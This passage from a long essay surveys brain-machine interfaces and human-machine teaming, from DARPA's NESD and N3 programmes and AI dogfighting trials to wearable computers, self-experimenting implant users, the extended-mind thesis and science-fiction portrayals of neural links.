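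IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program* reports that two of the six teams received $19.48 million and $18 million, though DARPA would not reveal the total budget. Each team had a year to show that it could record from brain tissue and stimulate it through the skull. Those that succeeded would have 18 months to test a device on living animals, and teams that passed this stage would go on to human tests. Four teams kept all their equipment outside the body and used light, ultrasound, and electric and magnetic fields. The other two planned to deliver something into the brain without surgery, such as the magnetic nanoparticles of the research company Battelle.

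| Programme | Target | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| NESD | Read from 1,000,000 neurons and write to 100,000, with 1,000 in both directions at once | Brown: 48 sensors on a rodent's cortex. Columbia: 65,536 electrodes, of which up to 1,024 can record at once, in pigs and monkeys |
| N3 | Read from and write to 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain, in 50 milliseconds, without surgery | Rice: genetically modified fruit flies that responded to a magnetic signal in about half a second |

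The targets come from DARPA's *Neural Engineering System Design* and DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, which mark both programmes as complete without listing any results.

Brown's sensors recorded and stimulated successfully, but there were only 48 of them, far short of 100,000, partly because the animal's brain was small. Brown University's *Researchers take step toward next-generation brain-computer interface system* (2021) estimates that the existing design could support 770 sensors.

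The Columbia chip is NESD's most impressive product. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) reports stable recordings for up to two weeks in pigs and two months in monkeys, from a flexible chip less than a twentieth of a millimetre thick. The electrodes lie on the brain's surface and each picks up the averaged activity of many cells, so their number does not show how many individual neurons the chip can record. The link can send 108 million bits a second out of the head. From recordings of a monkey's visual cortex, the researchers decoded the orientation of a pattern the animal was viewing, at 45 bits a second. That test used a narrow set of images and does not measure everything the recordings contain, but the link's capacity still far exceeds the information anyone has extracted through it. Columbia Engineering's *Silicon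 Chips on the Brain* (2025) says that short recordings during human surgery had begun.

N3 has achieved less. Researchers at Rice University altered certain neurons in fruit flies and used a magnetic field to heat nanoparticles, which activated the neurons and made the flies spread their wings. The Engineer's *Fruit fly study pushes research toward ‘holy grail for neurotechnologies’* puts the delay at about half a second, ten times N3's limit. The method also only sends signals to the brain and does not read them. Jacob Robinson, who led the work, says in Medical Xpress' *Wireless activation of targeted brain circuits in less than one second* (2022) that matching the brain's natural precision would probably require a response within a few hundredths of a second.

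Battelle reached the programme's second phase (Battelle, 2020). The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, another of the six contractors, later found that tiny deformations of neural tissue might provide a signal for recording brain activity without surgery. But the laboratory's *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* still described finding a new signal that could pass through scalp and skull as the major obstacle. No team appears to have reported the human demonstration that DARPA planned.

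### From the Pilot's Associate to the centaur

In the 1980s, DARPA began a serious attempt to share a pilot's work with a machine. The Pilot's Associate was one of the main applications of Strategic Computing, a large AI research programme that started in 1983. It was meant for the pilot of a single-seat fighter, who had no crew to help. One program would monitor the aircraft for faults, another would assess threats, and others would plan the route and tactics. A further program would infer what the pilot was trying to do and choose what to display.

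The associate was to infer the pilot's intentions from his use of the controls, without recording his brain activity. Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas demonstrated versions in simulators, but no fighter entered service with one. The Army adapted the idea for helicopters and tested it in an Apache in the late 1990s.

Human-machine teaming became central to US defence policy with the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon promoted from about 2014 to 2016. The name referred to two earlier attempts to offset an opponent's larger forces with better technology, first nuclear weapons and then precision-guided ones. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, wanted the next advantage to come from AI and autonomy. He borrowed the word "centaur" from chess and cited the two amateurs who had used three computers to win the first freestyle tournament.

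The analogy was already out of date, since by 2013 some chess commentators doubted that a human partner still improved a program's play at tournament speed. It also fitted combat poorly, because human help seemed to last longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, while a pilot in a dogfight may have a second or two. If chess is any guide, the human contribution should disappear soonest in the fastest kinds of fighting.

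### Dogfights in simulation and in the air

DARPA tested machines in one of these fast tasks, dogfighting, in August 2020. In the AlphaDogfight trials, programs from eight teams fought each other with guns in simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds.

The conditions favoured the program. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to work out from imperfect sensors. It also made head-on gun attacks at distances that safety rules forbid in training, with no risk of a real collision. The human wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft move. The result shows that software can outfly a person when both know the situation perfectly, but gives little evidence of whether it can work out the situation itself.

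The trials led into a DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution, in which the pilot was to become a commander who manages the battle while software handles the close manoeuvring. In December 2022 AI programs began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. The safety pilots did not have to take over during these fights, and officials declined to say who won. The flights gave better evidence than the simulation had that such software could control a real aircraft safely, but without a published score they do not show whether it fights better than a human pilot.

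By 2025 the US Air Force was flying prototypes of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters that it intends to send into battle alongside crewed ones. These aircraft fly themselves but take orders from a person, who may need only ordinary equipment to give them. In an October 2025 test, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone using a tablet in the cockpit.

### The argument from combat speed

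In DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), Emondi justified N3 by predicting that drones, AI and cyber operations might cause conflicts to unfold too quickly for people to manage with existing technology. He said a brain interface that needed no surgery could let commanders "remain meaningfully involved". His argument resembles Licklider's complaint about the commander whose results arrive after the battle.

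The argument assumes that the connection causes much of the delay. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button in response to a light, but the signal takes only about a fiftieth of a second to travel from the motor cortex to the hand. Most of the rest is spent seeing the light and preparing the response, which an interface that reads commands does not shorten. A commander who needs ten seconds to decide whether a radar contact is an airliner would still need almost ten seconds with a perfect brain link. In Emondi's future the commander causes the delay, rather than the computer as in Licklider's example.

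A brain interface might still help people handle more work, even if it does little to speed them up. DARPA also hoped that N3 would let people multitask during complex missions, and a machine that detected which warnings a commander had missed could repeat them. The biocybernetics and cognitive cockpit programmes aimed to provide this kind of help, but neither established it in regular use.

The opposing argument is that commanders will deal with speed by giving up individual decisions. They have done this in missile defence for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and fire at an incoming missile automatically once the crew has switched on that mode. Work himself said that the Pentagon would not generally delegate lethal decisions to machines, but would delegate authority where events moved too fast for humans to react, as in cyber and electronic warfare.

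Military writers say that a person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for approval, and "on the loop" if it acts unless the person intervenes. The power to intervene may be of little use when there are only seconds to act. In 2003 the Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles, and American batteries in Iraq shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews had authority over the weapon but very little time and too little information to recognise its mistake, and a faster way to send a veto would not have supplied that information.

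The evidence therefore favours the opposing argument for tasks that are over faster than a person can make a judgement. People can still choose the mission, set the limits on what a machine may attack and decide when to switch it on, because these decisions come before the fighting. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot.

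### Consent, responsibility and DARPA's answers

Some proposals would combine the two aims so closely that it would be hard to tell who had made a decision. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* reports that DARPA's biology office has described its ultimate goal as "BCI-AI fusion", in which a person and an AI communicate in both directions and share control of a task. This might keep a human in or on the loop. But if the AI detected the beginning of an intention, completed it and fired at the wrong vehicle, investigators would have to separate what the soldier decided from what the program inferred. The soldier might not be able to tell them, since Grey Walter's patients, if the story is true, were unsure even about changing a slide.

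Consent is a more immediate problem. A patient can refuse an implant without losing their job, but a soldier may be ordered to accept one. Around 2000, the US military disciplined hundreds of service members who refused an anthrax vaccine. Even without an order, a soldier might accept a brain interface if the best assignments went to people who had one. *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface* calls for exploring such issues before the military starts using the technology.

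DARPA has responded partly through its procedures. Independent legal and ethical experts advised it while it designed N3, and civilian regulators took part from the start. Teams that applied had to explain how they would identify ethical problems. The agency also encourages publication so that outsiders can discuss the results. These measures are useful for research, but advisers cannot bind a future commander, and a regulator's finding that a device is safe does not give a soldier the right to refuse it.

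The other answer is the design of N3 itself. Emondi compared the headset to protective gear that service members put on for a mission and then take off. A removable headset meets much of the objection to permanent implants, at least for the versions that leave nothing in the brain, but it does not settle who may keep the recordings. DARPA listed privacy and information security among the questions that NESD's teams were to explore with the Food and Drug Administration, but that agency regulates medical devices and has no authority over what an army does with its soldiers' data.

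## Wearable computers, implants and self-experiment

DARPA designed its brain headset to come off at the end of a mission. Some civilian inventors have instead worn their devices all day for years, or put them under their skin, and a few say the device has become part of them. It is unclear whether that requires the device to be inside the body, exchange signals with the nerves, or do something the person would otherwise do by thinking. Being inside the body may not be a good test, because a chip in the hand may do no more than a card in a wallet, while a notebook's owner may be unable to manage without it.

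Most of these inventors tested their devices on themselves. They could report on months or years of use, which few experiments provide, but they had built the devices and wanted them to work.

### A roulette computer worked by the toes

The mathematician Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a wearable computer in 1960 and 1961 to beat casinos at roulette. Thorp writes in *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* that casinos usually accepted bets until shortly before the ball dropped, so anyone who could measure the speed of the ball and the wheel had time to bet on where the ball would land.

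Shannon stood by the wheel with a computer the size of a cigarette pack and worked switches in his shoes with his big toes. Once he had timed the wheel, the computer transmitted a repeating scale of eight tones, one for each eighth of the wheel as it passed a fixed mark. He pressed a switch when the ball passed the mark, which made the tones play faster, and pressed again when the ball passed it again. The tones then stopped, and the last one indicated which eighth to bet on. Thorp heard the tones at the far end of the table through a tiny loudspeaker in his ear.

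A winning bet on one number in roulette returns 36 times the stake, so if the number comes up with probability *p*, the expected gain on each dollar is 36*p* − 1. An American wheel has 38 pockets, so someone who guesses loses about 5 per cent on average (36/38 − 1). Thorp and Shannon calculated a gain of about 44 per cent from their laboratory tests. That requires *p* to be only 0.04, or one in 25, so the predictions could be quite rough. Their typical error was about 10 pockets, and a typical error of up to about 16 would still have made a profit.

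The two men also trained themselves with a strobe light that showed how early or late they had pressed, and cut their timing errors from about 0.03 seconds to 0.01. They eventually became almost as accurate with their toes as with their hands. They bet with ten-cent chips in Las Vegas in the summer of 1961, and Thorp writes that the results agreed with the laboratory figure, though he doesn't say how many spins they played. The hair-thin wires to the loudspeaker kept breaking, so they never bet seriously. Nevada banned such devices in 1985.

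### Wearing a computer every day

Thorp and Shannon took their computer off when they left the casino, but Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer, came to wear his for most of the day. He began building wearable computers as a teenager around 1980. In his EyeTap glasses, a camera receives the light that would have entered the eye, and a display shows the wearer a processed version of the scene. The computer can enlarge a distant sign or cover an advertisement.

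Mann recalled that an early design, whose camera did not line up with his eye, disturbed his vision even after he took it off. In 2002, airport security staff in Newfoundland made him remove his equipment. He said he became so disoriented that he fell, and he boarded his flight in a wheelchair. His brain may well have adapted to the glasses, since people who wear distorting lenses for days also need time to readjust. But nobody measured his balance before and after, and he was seeking compensation at the time.

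Mann had brought his equipment to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1991, and Thad Starner, another student there, began wearing a computer daily in 1993. The MIT group regarded Thorp and Shannon as predecessors. *1966 Eudaemonic Pie*, a history Snow and DeVaul wrote for an event called "I Wanna Be a Cyborg", credits them with the first wearable computer. Starner read from a small display in front of one eye and typed with one hand. His keyboard, like Engelbart's five-key pad, produced letters from combinations of keys. He could take notes during a conversation and consult notes he had made years before.

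Bradley Rhodes, who worked with Starner, wrote a program called the Remembrance Agent to show people relevant notes they might not remember having. It continually compared the words its user was typing with the user's old notes and emails, and listed the closest matches at the bottom of the screen. A student typing lecture notes might see the title of a paper they had forgotten reading. The owner of Bush's memex would have had to build such links by hand. In experiments for his 2000 doctoral thesis, Rhodes found that people retrieved and used more information with programs of this kind than with an ordinary search engine. He tested access to records, not whether people's own memory improved.

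Starner thought a display in the line of sight would distract its wearer less than a laptop or phone. He later helped Google develop Glass, spectacles with a small screen. In 2014, other researchers tested Glass in a driving simulator. Drivers who exchanged messages through Glass recovered more quickly from a sudden braking event than those who used a phone, but messaging made both groups drive worse.

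### Warwick's two implants

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, had doctors put a chip in his arm in August 1998 in a 15-minute operation under local anaesthetic, according to IT World Canada's *Implanted technology keeps bionic man connected*. It was a radio-frequency identification (RFID) chip, which sends a code to a nearby reader. The chip was difficult to sterilise. Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants* reports that one exploded in boiling water, and that Warwick then heated another in an oven and took antibiotics.

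For about nine days, antennas around Warwick's department tracked the chip. A computer said "Hello" when he came in, opened the door of his laboratory and switched on the lights. In *Cyborg 1.0*, Warwick writes that he wanted to find out whether information could pass to and from an implant. It could, but vets were already using similar chips to identify pets. Times Higher Education's *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* objected that a badge on his shirt would have had the same effect, which is right except that a badge is easier to leave at home.

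Warwick's 2002 implant did things that a badge could not. On 14 March, surgeons in Oxford fired an array of 100 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, into the median nerve at his left wrist, which carries feeling from much of the hand and commands to some of its muscles. Warwick wrote in Times Higher Education's *Don's Diary* (2002) that he did not need the operation and that it could permanently damage his hand. According to Selim and Drinkell's *The Bionic Connection* (2002), 22 wires ran under the skin to a connector near his elbow, so he could use only some of the electrodes at a time.

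The array stayed in for 96 days. *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2003) describes how Warwick used it to control a robotic hand fitted with sensors for force and slip. The electrodes picked up nerve signals as he moved his own hand, and a computer turned them into commands for the robot. Signals from the robot's sensors went back into the nerve as electrical pulses, providing the feedback Wiener had wanted for artificial limbs. Warwick could grip an object with suitable force while blindfolded. The system also worked when he was in New York and the robot hand was in Reading.

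In other tests, Warwick steered an electric wheelchair by opening and closing his hand, and sensed nearby objects through pulses from ultrasonic sensors on a cap. He became much better at interpreting the stimulation during the trial, and the team concluded that he had learned to process it. They ended the trial because the connection through his skin was wearing out. He had no infection, and later tests found no measurable lasting damage.

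Surgeons also put three wires into the arm of Warwick's wife, Irena, for less than a day. When she moved a finger, a computer detected the nerve signal and sent a pulse to Warwick's nerve, which he felt as a tingle. The link also worked in the other direction, and Collins, a reporter for the New Zealand Herald, writes that Irena felt something like a bolt of lightning run down her palm when her husband lifted his finger. *Thought communication and control* (Warwick, Gasson and colleagues, 2004) describes the link, but the signals came from nerves in the arm and carried no thoughts. To send a word, the couple would have needed a code such as Morse, which they could also have sent with a buzzer.

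Specialists had been dismissive from the start. Nick Donaldson of University College London said in New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002) that the project would contribute nothing to neuroscience. The Register's *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* (2001) had already accused Warwick of "baseless claims of scientific advance". The neuroscientist John Chapin told Selim and Drinkell that thought-to-thought communication was effectively impossible, because abstract thought is spread throughout the brain. Warwick replied that the brain is remarkably good at adjusting to new information. This does not answer Chapin's objection, because a brain can adapt only to a signal that a device has already extracted.

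Donaldson spoke eight days after the operation, before there were any results. Philip Kennedy, a neurologist who had put electrodes in the brains of paralysed patients, defended Warwick, arguing that any observation in such a new field was important, especially one on a human. The University of Reading's *Interfacing brains with machines* claims that the absence of adverse effects helped later researchers win ethical approval to implant the same kind of array in paralysed people. The university wrote this to demonstrate the impact of its research, so it had a reason to judge the work generously, but it lists a Harvard neurologist, identified only by job title, among the people who could confirm its claims.

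The useful result was therefore mainly about safety, and it came from one arm. Warwick's tasks did not require surgery, since electrodes on the skin of the forearm can detect a hand opening or closing, and a vibrating pad can convey the force of a grip. The London Review of Books' *short cuts* complained that he made no good case for implanting machinery. Warwick (2013), in *The Diminishing Human-Machine Interface*, answers that he wanted to investigate enhancement in practice, and lists the ultrasonic sense as a success. He is right that somebody has to be the first healthy subject, but comparing the implant with equipment worn outside the body would have been more informative.

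According to Live Science's *Who was the first cyborg?*, Warwick says he became a cyborg in 2002, because that year's implant connected to his nervous system. Neither of his implants made him a cyborg in the 1960 sense, since neither regulated his body.

### A colour antenna and a brain implant

Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born seeing only in shades of grey, has worn a colour sensor since the early 2000s. A camera on an antenna that arches over his head detects the hue in front of him, and a chip converts it into a note, with red lowest and violet highest. He first listened through headphones. After an ethics committee refused to approve surgery, he found a surgeon, who stayed anonymous, to fix the antenna to his skull, and he now hears the notes through the bone. The antenna also detects some infrared and ultraviolet light.

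Harbisson says he memorised the notes at first but now perceives colours directly and dreams in them. Long practice could well make the translation effortless, as it does in reading. Still, the antenna gives him information about colour as sound, which someone with a camera and an earphone could also receive. By his account the important change came with learning, which he began before the surgery.

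Kennedy took a much greater risk than Warwick or Harbisson. He had developed an electrode that neurons grow into, and hoped to use it to restore speech, but US regulators had stopped him from implanting it in more patients. In June 2014, aged 66, he had a surgeon in Belize place electrodes in the part of his own motor cortex that controls speech. He woke unable to speak properly, apparently because his brain had swollen, and took some time to recover. He had the electronics added in a second operation. The wound did not close over them, so after several weeks of recording he had the electronics removed, leaving the electrodes in his brain.

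Kennedy did have a scientific reason to use a healthy brain. A patient who cannot speak provides no speech to compare with the recordings. Humphrey and Hochberg had pointed out the same difficulty with paralysed limbs. Kennedy could say a sound aloud, then imagine saying it, and compare the two. He reported similar patterns of activity among 65 neurons in both cases. But he had only a few weeks of data from one man, and other researchers were already recording speech from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

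### Grinders

Grinders implant devices in their own bodies outside the medical system, usually with help from a body piercer or each other. Many are transhumanists who do not want to wait for companies or doctors to offer enhancements. Others want to gain a new sense or carry a key they can't lose.

The simplest implant for a new sense is a small coated magnet under the skin of a fingertip. The alternating magnetic field around a transformer or a microwave oven makes the magnet vibrate, so the wearer can feel that the appliance is running. Warwick, whose department also studied magnets, calls them an entry-level implant. Identification chips are the other common implant. Amal Graafstra, an American, put one in his hand in 2005 to open a door because he was tired of locking himself out. In 2013 he founded Dangerous Things, which sells implants.

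In 2013 Tim Cannon, a software developer in Pittsburgh, had a more ambitious device implanted in his forearm. Circadia, built by his group Grindhouse Wetware, was a battery-powered sensor about the size of a pack of cards, and a body-modification artist sewed it in without anaesthetic. It measured his temperature, which a thermometer strapped to the arm could have done more safely, and sent the readings to his phone. Cannon had it taken out after about three months. Neither Circadia nor the pump carried by Clynes and Kline's rat formed a complete feedback loop, because the pump injected without measuring anything and Circadia did not act on its readings.

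Lepht Anonym, a British grinder, operated at home with kitchen tools and used vodka as a disinfectant. Anonym went without anaesthetics because they are hard to obtain without a medical licence, and has described infections and hospital visits as a result of the operations. The journalist Quinn Norton had a magnet put in her finger in 2005, but its coating failed within months, her finger became infected, and the magnet broke up when a doctor tried to remove it. Magnets can also be dangerous in an MRI scanner. These are individual accounts, and the rate of injury is unknown because nobody counts how many grinders there are.

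By 2026 the scene seemed to have settled on chips and magnets, and no powered implant like Circadia appears to have become an ordinary product. Dangerous Things was still in business and ran a forum where customers compared experiences. In late 2025 Zi Teng Wang, an American magician, reported that he had forgotten the password for the chip in his hand and could no longer change what was stored on it.

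### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that something can be part of a person's mind without surgery or a connection to the nerves. They began with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Players take about a second to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their imagination but about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button, so they often rotate it on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers proposed that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside it.

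They then applied this to belief, using two imaginary people who want to see an exhibition in New York:

1. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. She already believed this before she called it to mind.
2. It was a belief because the stored information was available to guide what she did, given that she wanted to see the exhibition.
3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes. The entry guides him as Inga's memory guides her.
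4. Otto's information is outside his skin, but its location alone is no reason to treat it differently.
5. Otto therefore also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he has it with him constantly, finds what he needs in it easily and trusts it at once. They did not mean that everything in a library is part of a reader's mind. They considered also requiring that Otto had consciously accepted the information in the past, but were unsure about this.

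By these standards, Starner's notes come close to being part of his mind. Warwick's identification chip does not, because he never used its code in thinking. Nevada's 1985 law is contrary to Clark and Chalmers's view, because it forbids gamblers to keep track of the cards with a device but allows them to keep the same count in their heads, as Thorp did.

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark concluded that people are already cyborgs because human brains readily make tools part of how they solve problems. His claim is narrower than Kelly's about stone scrapers, since the tool has to be reliable and closely involved in thinking. It also weakens the case for implants, because if a notebook can be part of the mind, an implant has to offer something more, such as greater speed or a signal that the senses cannot carry.

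Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied that relying on a thing does not make it part of you. They noted that thinking depends on oxygen from the lungs, which do not think. Clark answered that he had never inferred this from reliance alone. In his view, the notebook counts because its entries do the same job as memory, which they could not do unless the person always had access to them.

This moves the dispute to the third premise, that the entry works as Inga's memory does. Human memory blends new information with old, fades, and is better for things people worked out themselves, while an entry in ink stays as it was written. Otto also has to find and read it. Clark regards such differences as details, since we would still say a Martian had beliefs if its memory stored exact copies. Whether they are details depends on what we want to explain. The notebook and the memory are interchangeable if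 we want to explain why Otto walked to 53rd Street, but not if we want to predict what he will forget or misremember.

Both sides can agree that Otto could not find the museum without his notebook. They would disagree about whether someone who stole it had only taken his property or had also damaged his mind. The same question arises about the guards who took Mann's glasses.

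## Brain links and merger in science fiction

Science-fiction writers had long imagined losses like the theft of Otto's notebook, usually with a device in the head instead of a notebook and a hacker or an employer instead of a thief.

Brain links appeared in fiction before the experiments of the 1960s. In "Camouflage" (1945) by Henry Kuttner and C. L. Moore, which SF Encyclopedia lists among early cyborg stories, a human brain in a box pilots a spaceship directly. Writers could assume that such a link worked, although engineers found making it work the hardest part. Their stories therefore don't show that a device is feasible, but they can show what its user might lose even if it worked perfectly.

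### Links for control and access

In Samuel Delany's *Nova* (1968), nearly everyone has sockets in the wrists and spine, and workers plug into the machines they operate, from cleaning equipment to starships. A philosopher in the novel had blamed modern unhappiness on people's loss of contact with their work, and the sockets restore that contact. But people who refuse the sockets can find hardly any work.

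Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981) is about hackers who enter a worldwide computer network through electrodes on the scalp. The link runs at about 50,000 baud, too slow to carry even a television picture. It supplies only cues, and the user imagines the details, so a hacker crossing an imaginary swamp feels water in his boots. Vinge thus avoided the problem of writing detailed sensations into the brain.

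The hackers use invented names because anyone who learns a hacker's true name can find and threaten that person. Government agents learn the main character's true name and threaten him into hunting a mysterious opponent, which Salon (1999) describes as "a malign artificial intelligence". To defeat it, he and an ally seize much of the network's computing power and can briefly think far beyond the human range. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) classes the novella as a story of enhancement through uploading, but this fits only the ending, in which the ally, an old woman, is moving her personality into the network before she dies. The main character keeps his body, and the government can still arrest him.

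William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) has a more capable link. Its electrodes both stimulate the brain to produce sensations and read the brain's responses, as Cyberartsweb's *Cyberspace and Neuroscience* explains. The electrodes rest on the skin, so the device would be similar to the two-way headset that DARPA began trying to develop in 2018.

Gibson's hacker, Case, has stolen from his employers, and they have punished him by damaging his nervous system with a toxin so that he can no longer connect. A new employer pays for the repair but has surgeons leave sacs of the same toxin in his blood vessels. The sacs will dissolve unless he finishes a job in time. Case's skill depends on his nerves, so anyone who can damage or repair them can make him work. An artificial intelligence directs the new employer and wants to merge with another one. The novel ends with the merger of these two machines,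 which the human characters were hired to help bring about.

### Amplified intellect

Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he was in his last year of high school in 1962 when he decided to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. He thought he might be the first author to do so. But Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", a story of war in space, came out in March of that year, and Vinge (2005) listed it as the earliest story he knew of in which such a link amplifies intelligence.

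When Vinge described his plot to his younger sister, she said it sounded dull except for the part where the scientists first test the amplifier on a chimpanzee. He wrote that part as "Bookworm, Run!", and the magazine *Analog* published it in 1966.

The chimpanzee, Norman, lives in tunnels under Michigan. Researchers have linked his brain to an optical computer, programmed to work with it as closely as the parts of a human brain work together. To program it, they had to connect it to the computer that holds all the US government's files, and apparently nobody ever disconnected the two. The daily flow of data from the files rises from its normal level of about 10¹⁰ bits to 10¹⁴. By the time anyone finds the cause, Norman has taken in about 10¹⁵ bits, everything the government has on record. He realises that he has been found out and runs away.

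Vinge had started from the idea that memory is only the retrieval of information, so hardware could do it. His story contains two good objections. The first is that Norman has the facts but cannot reliably select among them, and selection was what Ashby had wanted to amplify. When Norman needs a password at a hidden door, he instead recalls a secret report on the mathematics of passwords, in such detail that he screams. The second is that he has, in Engelbart's terms, the artifact without the training. Flying a stolen light aircraft, he remembers the manual's warning against climbing steeply at low speed, but he sees a fence ahead, pulls back hard and stalls.

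Vinge hoped to follow this with the more important story, about a human with amplified intelligence. When he tried to write such a story, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author can describe a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, but can only guess what someone far more intelligent would think or do. Vinge later based his idea of the Singularity on the same difficulty.

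In 2005 Vinge passed on another objection, from his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis argued that people carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, which amplification would make more dangerous, while a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge accepted that the danger was real. But he thought secret military research on amplification could not be banned, so he wanted to encourage public research and spread its benefits to as many people as possible. Gannis's comparison favours the machine only if its designers can give it better motives than evolution gave us.

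### Rebuilt bodies and lost selves

In Martin Caidin's *Cyborg* (1972), the test pilot Steve Austin loses both legs, an arm and the sight of one eye in a crash. A secret government agency pays for powerful artificial replacements, and in return he has to work for it as a spy. Austin, who has already tried to kill himself, resents this at first. His new strength can't free him from the debt, because it is the reason the agency wants him. The television series based on the novel, *The Six Million Dollar Man*, made the bionic limbs famous.

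The Cybermen of the BBC series *Doctor Who* (1966) have replaced most of their bodies to survive and removed their emotions to stay sane. They convert other people by force. Kit Pedler, the medical researcher who invented them with the writer Gerry Davis, worried about where surgery with artificial parts might lead. He imagined people who kept replacing parts until feeling became an obstacle, whereas Clynes and Kline had wanted the cyborg's devices to leave their wearer free to feel.

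Alice Sheldon, writing as James Tiptree Jr., imagined a brain link owned by an employer in "The Girl Who Was Plugged In" (1973). In the story, advertising is illegal, so companies pay celebrities to be seen using their products. One company grows a beautiful girl, Delphi, who has no working mind of her own. It recruits P. Burke, a disfigured young woman who has attempted suicide, to operate Delphi by remote control. Burke lies wired up in an underground cabinet while her brain receives what Delphi senses and moves Delphi's limbs.

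Burke agrees to the work and loves being Delphi. But the company owns the body, the cabinet and the connection, so she cannot leave without losing the only life she values. A rich young man falls in love with Delphi and decides the company is controlling her through implants. He breaks in to free her, meets Burke trailing her wires, and kills her in horror. He was right about the implants, but he had not understood that they connected Delphi to Burke, who was the person he loved.

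The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, are a compound mind much like Bernal's, joined by implants. But they take their members by force and suppress their separate wills, whereas Bernal had assumed that people would join willingly. He did not explain how a member could leave once the memories were shared, or how anyone could tell whether a member still wanted to belong.

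The Borg story also shows a practical weakness of linked minds. In a 1990 episode, the crew recover their captain, whom the Borg have absorbed, and use his connection to order the whole collective to sleep. Bernal had relied on new members to keep a compound mind alive, but one false command might reach every member, including new ones, through the links that join them.

Masamune Shirow's manga *Ghost in the Shell* (1989) is about the hacking of individual minds. Most of its characters have a "cyberbrain", which connects the living brain to a network, and a skilled intruder can use it to plant memories. One victim commits crimes for the sake of a family he remembers but never had, and he cannot discover this by examining his own memory.

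The same story contains one of the clearest fictional mergers between a person and an AI. A program called the Puppeteer claims to be alive and asks Major Kusanagi, a police officer with an artificial body, to fuse with it. It could copy itself, but the copies would be identical, so a single virus might destroy them all. By joining with her it would produce something new, as parents do. She asks whether she would remain herself, and it cannot promise that. She agrees, and the resulting being is neither of them. The Puppeteer gives a clear reason why a program might want to merge, but gives Kusanagi less reason to do so.

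### Banks's neural lace

In Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a galaxy-spanning civilisation, most people who have a brain link are glad to have it. The Culture Wiki's *Neural lace*, a reference page by fans, collects the details from the books. An implanted seed grows into a mesh of fine wires throughout the brain, adding less than half a per cent to its bulk. The lace improves memory, looks up information, carries messages and lets its owner control machines as if they were parts of the body. The owner can also have it removed. In one method, the lace withers over a year and the body absorbs most of it.

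Banks did include dangers. Under extreme conditions, an enemy might corrupt a lace and control its host. A lace can also record a copy of its owner's mind. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a murdered slave wakes in a new body because a visitor had given her a lace years before without her knowledge or consent. Elsewhere in the novel, several societies use the same ability to copy minds to punish the dead by torturing them in artificial hells.

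The lace is benign partly because the Culture, which provides it, has no money and no employers. Nobody there can threaten to switch off a lace over an unpaid debt or a broken contract, as Case's or Burke's employers might. A company that sold such a device could make the same threat.

The lace also does not make people equal to the Minds, the machines that rule the Culture. It can speed up awareness to nearly the level of an AI, but even its richest displays contain only a fraction of what a Mind experiences. People live well because the Minds are friendly to them. The novels therefore give little support to Elon Musk's 2016 suggestion that a lace could help people keep up with machines.

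### What engineers borrowed

Musk has said he borrowed the name, and his liking for the novels is well documented. Carroll notes in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* that Musk named several SpaceX craft after Culture ships and in 2018 called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Boucher and McAvan (2026) report in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* that Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman also name Banks as a favorite author.

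The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025) goes further, stating that the lace directly inspired Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. The lace may well have inspired the company's aim, but the design owes less to Banks, since a surgical robot inserts the electrodes of Neuralink's device, whereas the lace grows from a seed.

Another device looks much more like Banks's but has a weaker connection to him. In 2015 a group led by the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber described an electronic mesh so flexible that they could inject it into the brain through a needle. Gizmodo used the fictional name in its article *Scientists Just Invented the Neural Lace*. In a 2016 interview, which Nautilus republished as *Will This “Neural Lace” Brain Implant Help Us Compete with AI?* (2018), Lieber accepted the name and said that brain tissue grows all through the mesh. His group had recorded brain activity in mice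 for at least eight months. But he traced the work to his own research on tiny electronic wires from about 2000 and to the problem that rigid implants damage soft tissue, and he did not say that the novels had given him the idea.

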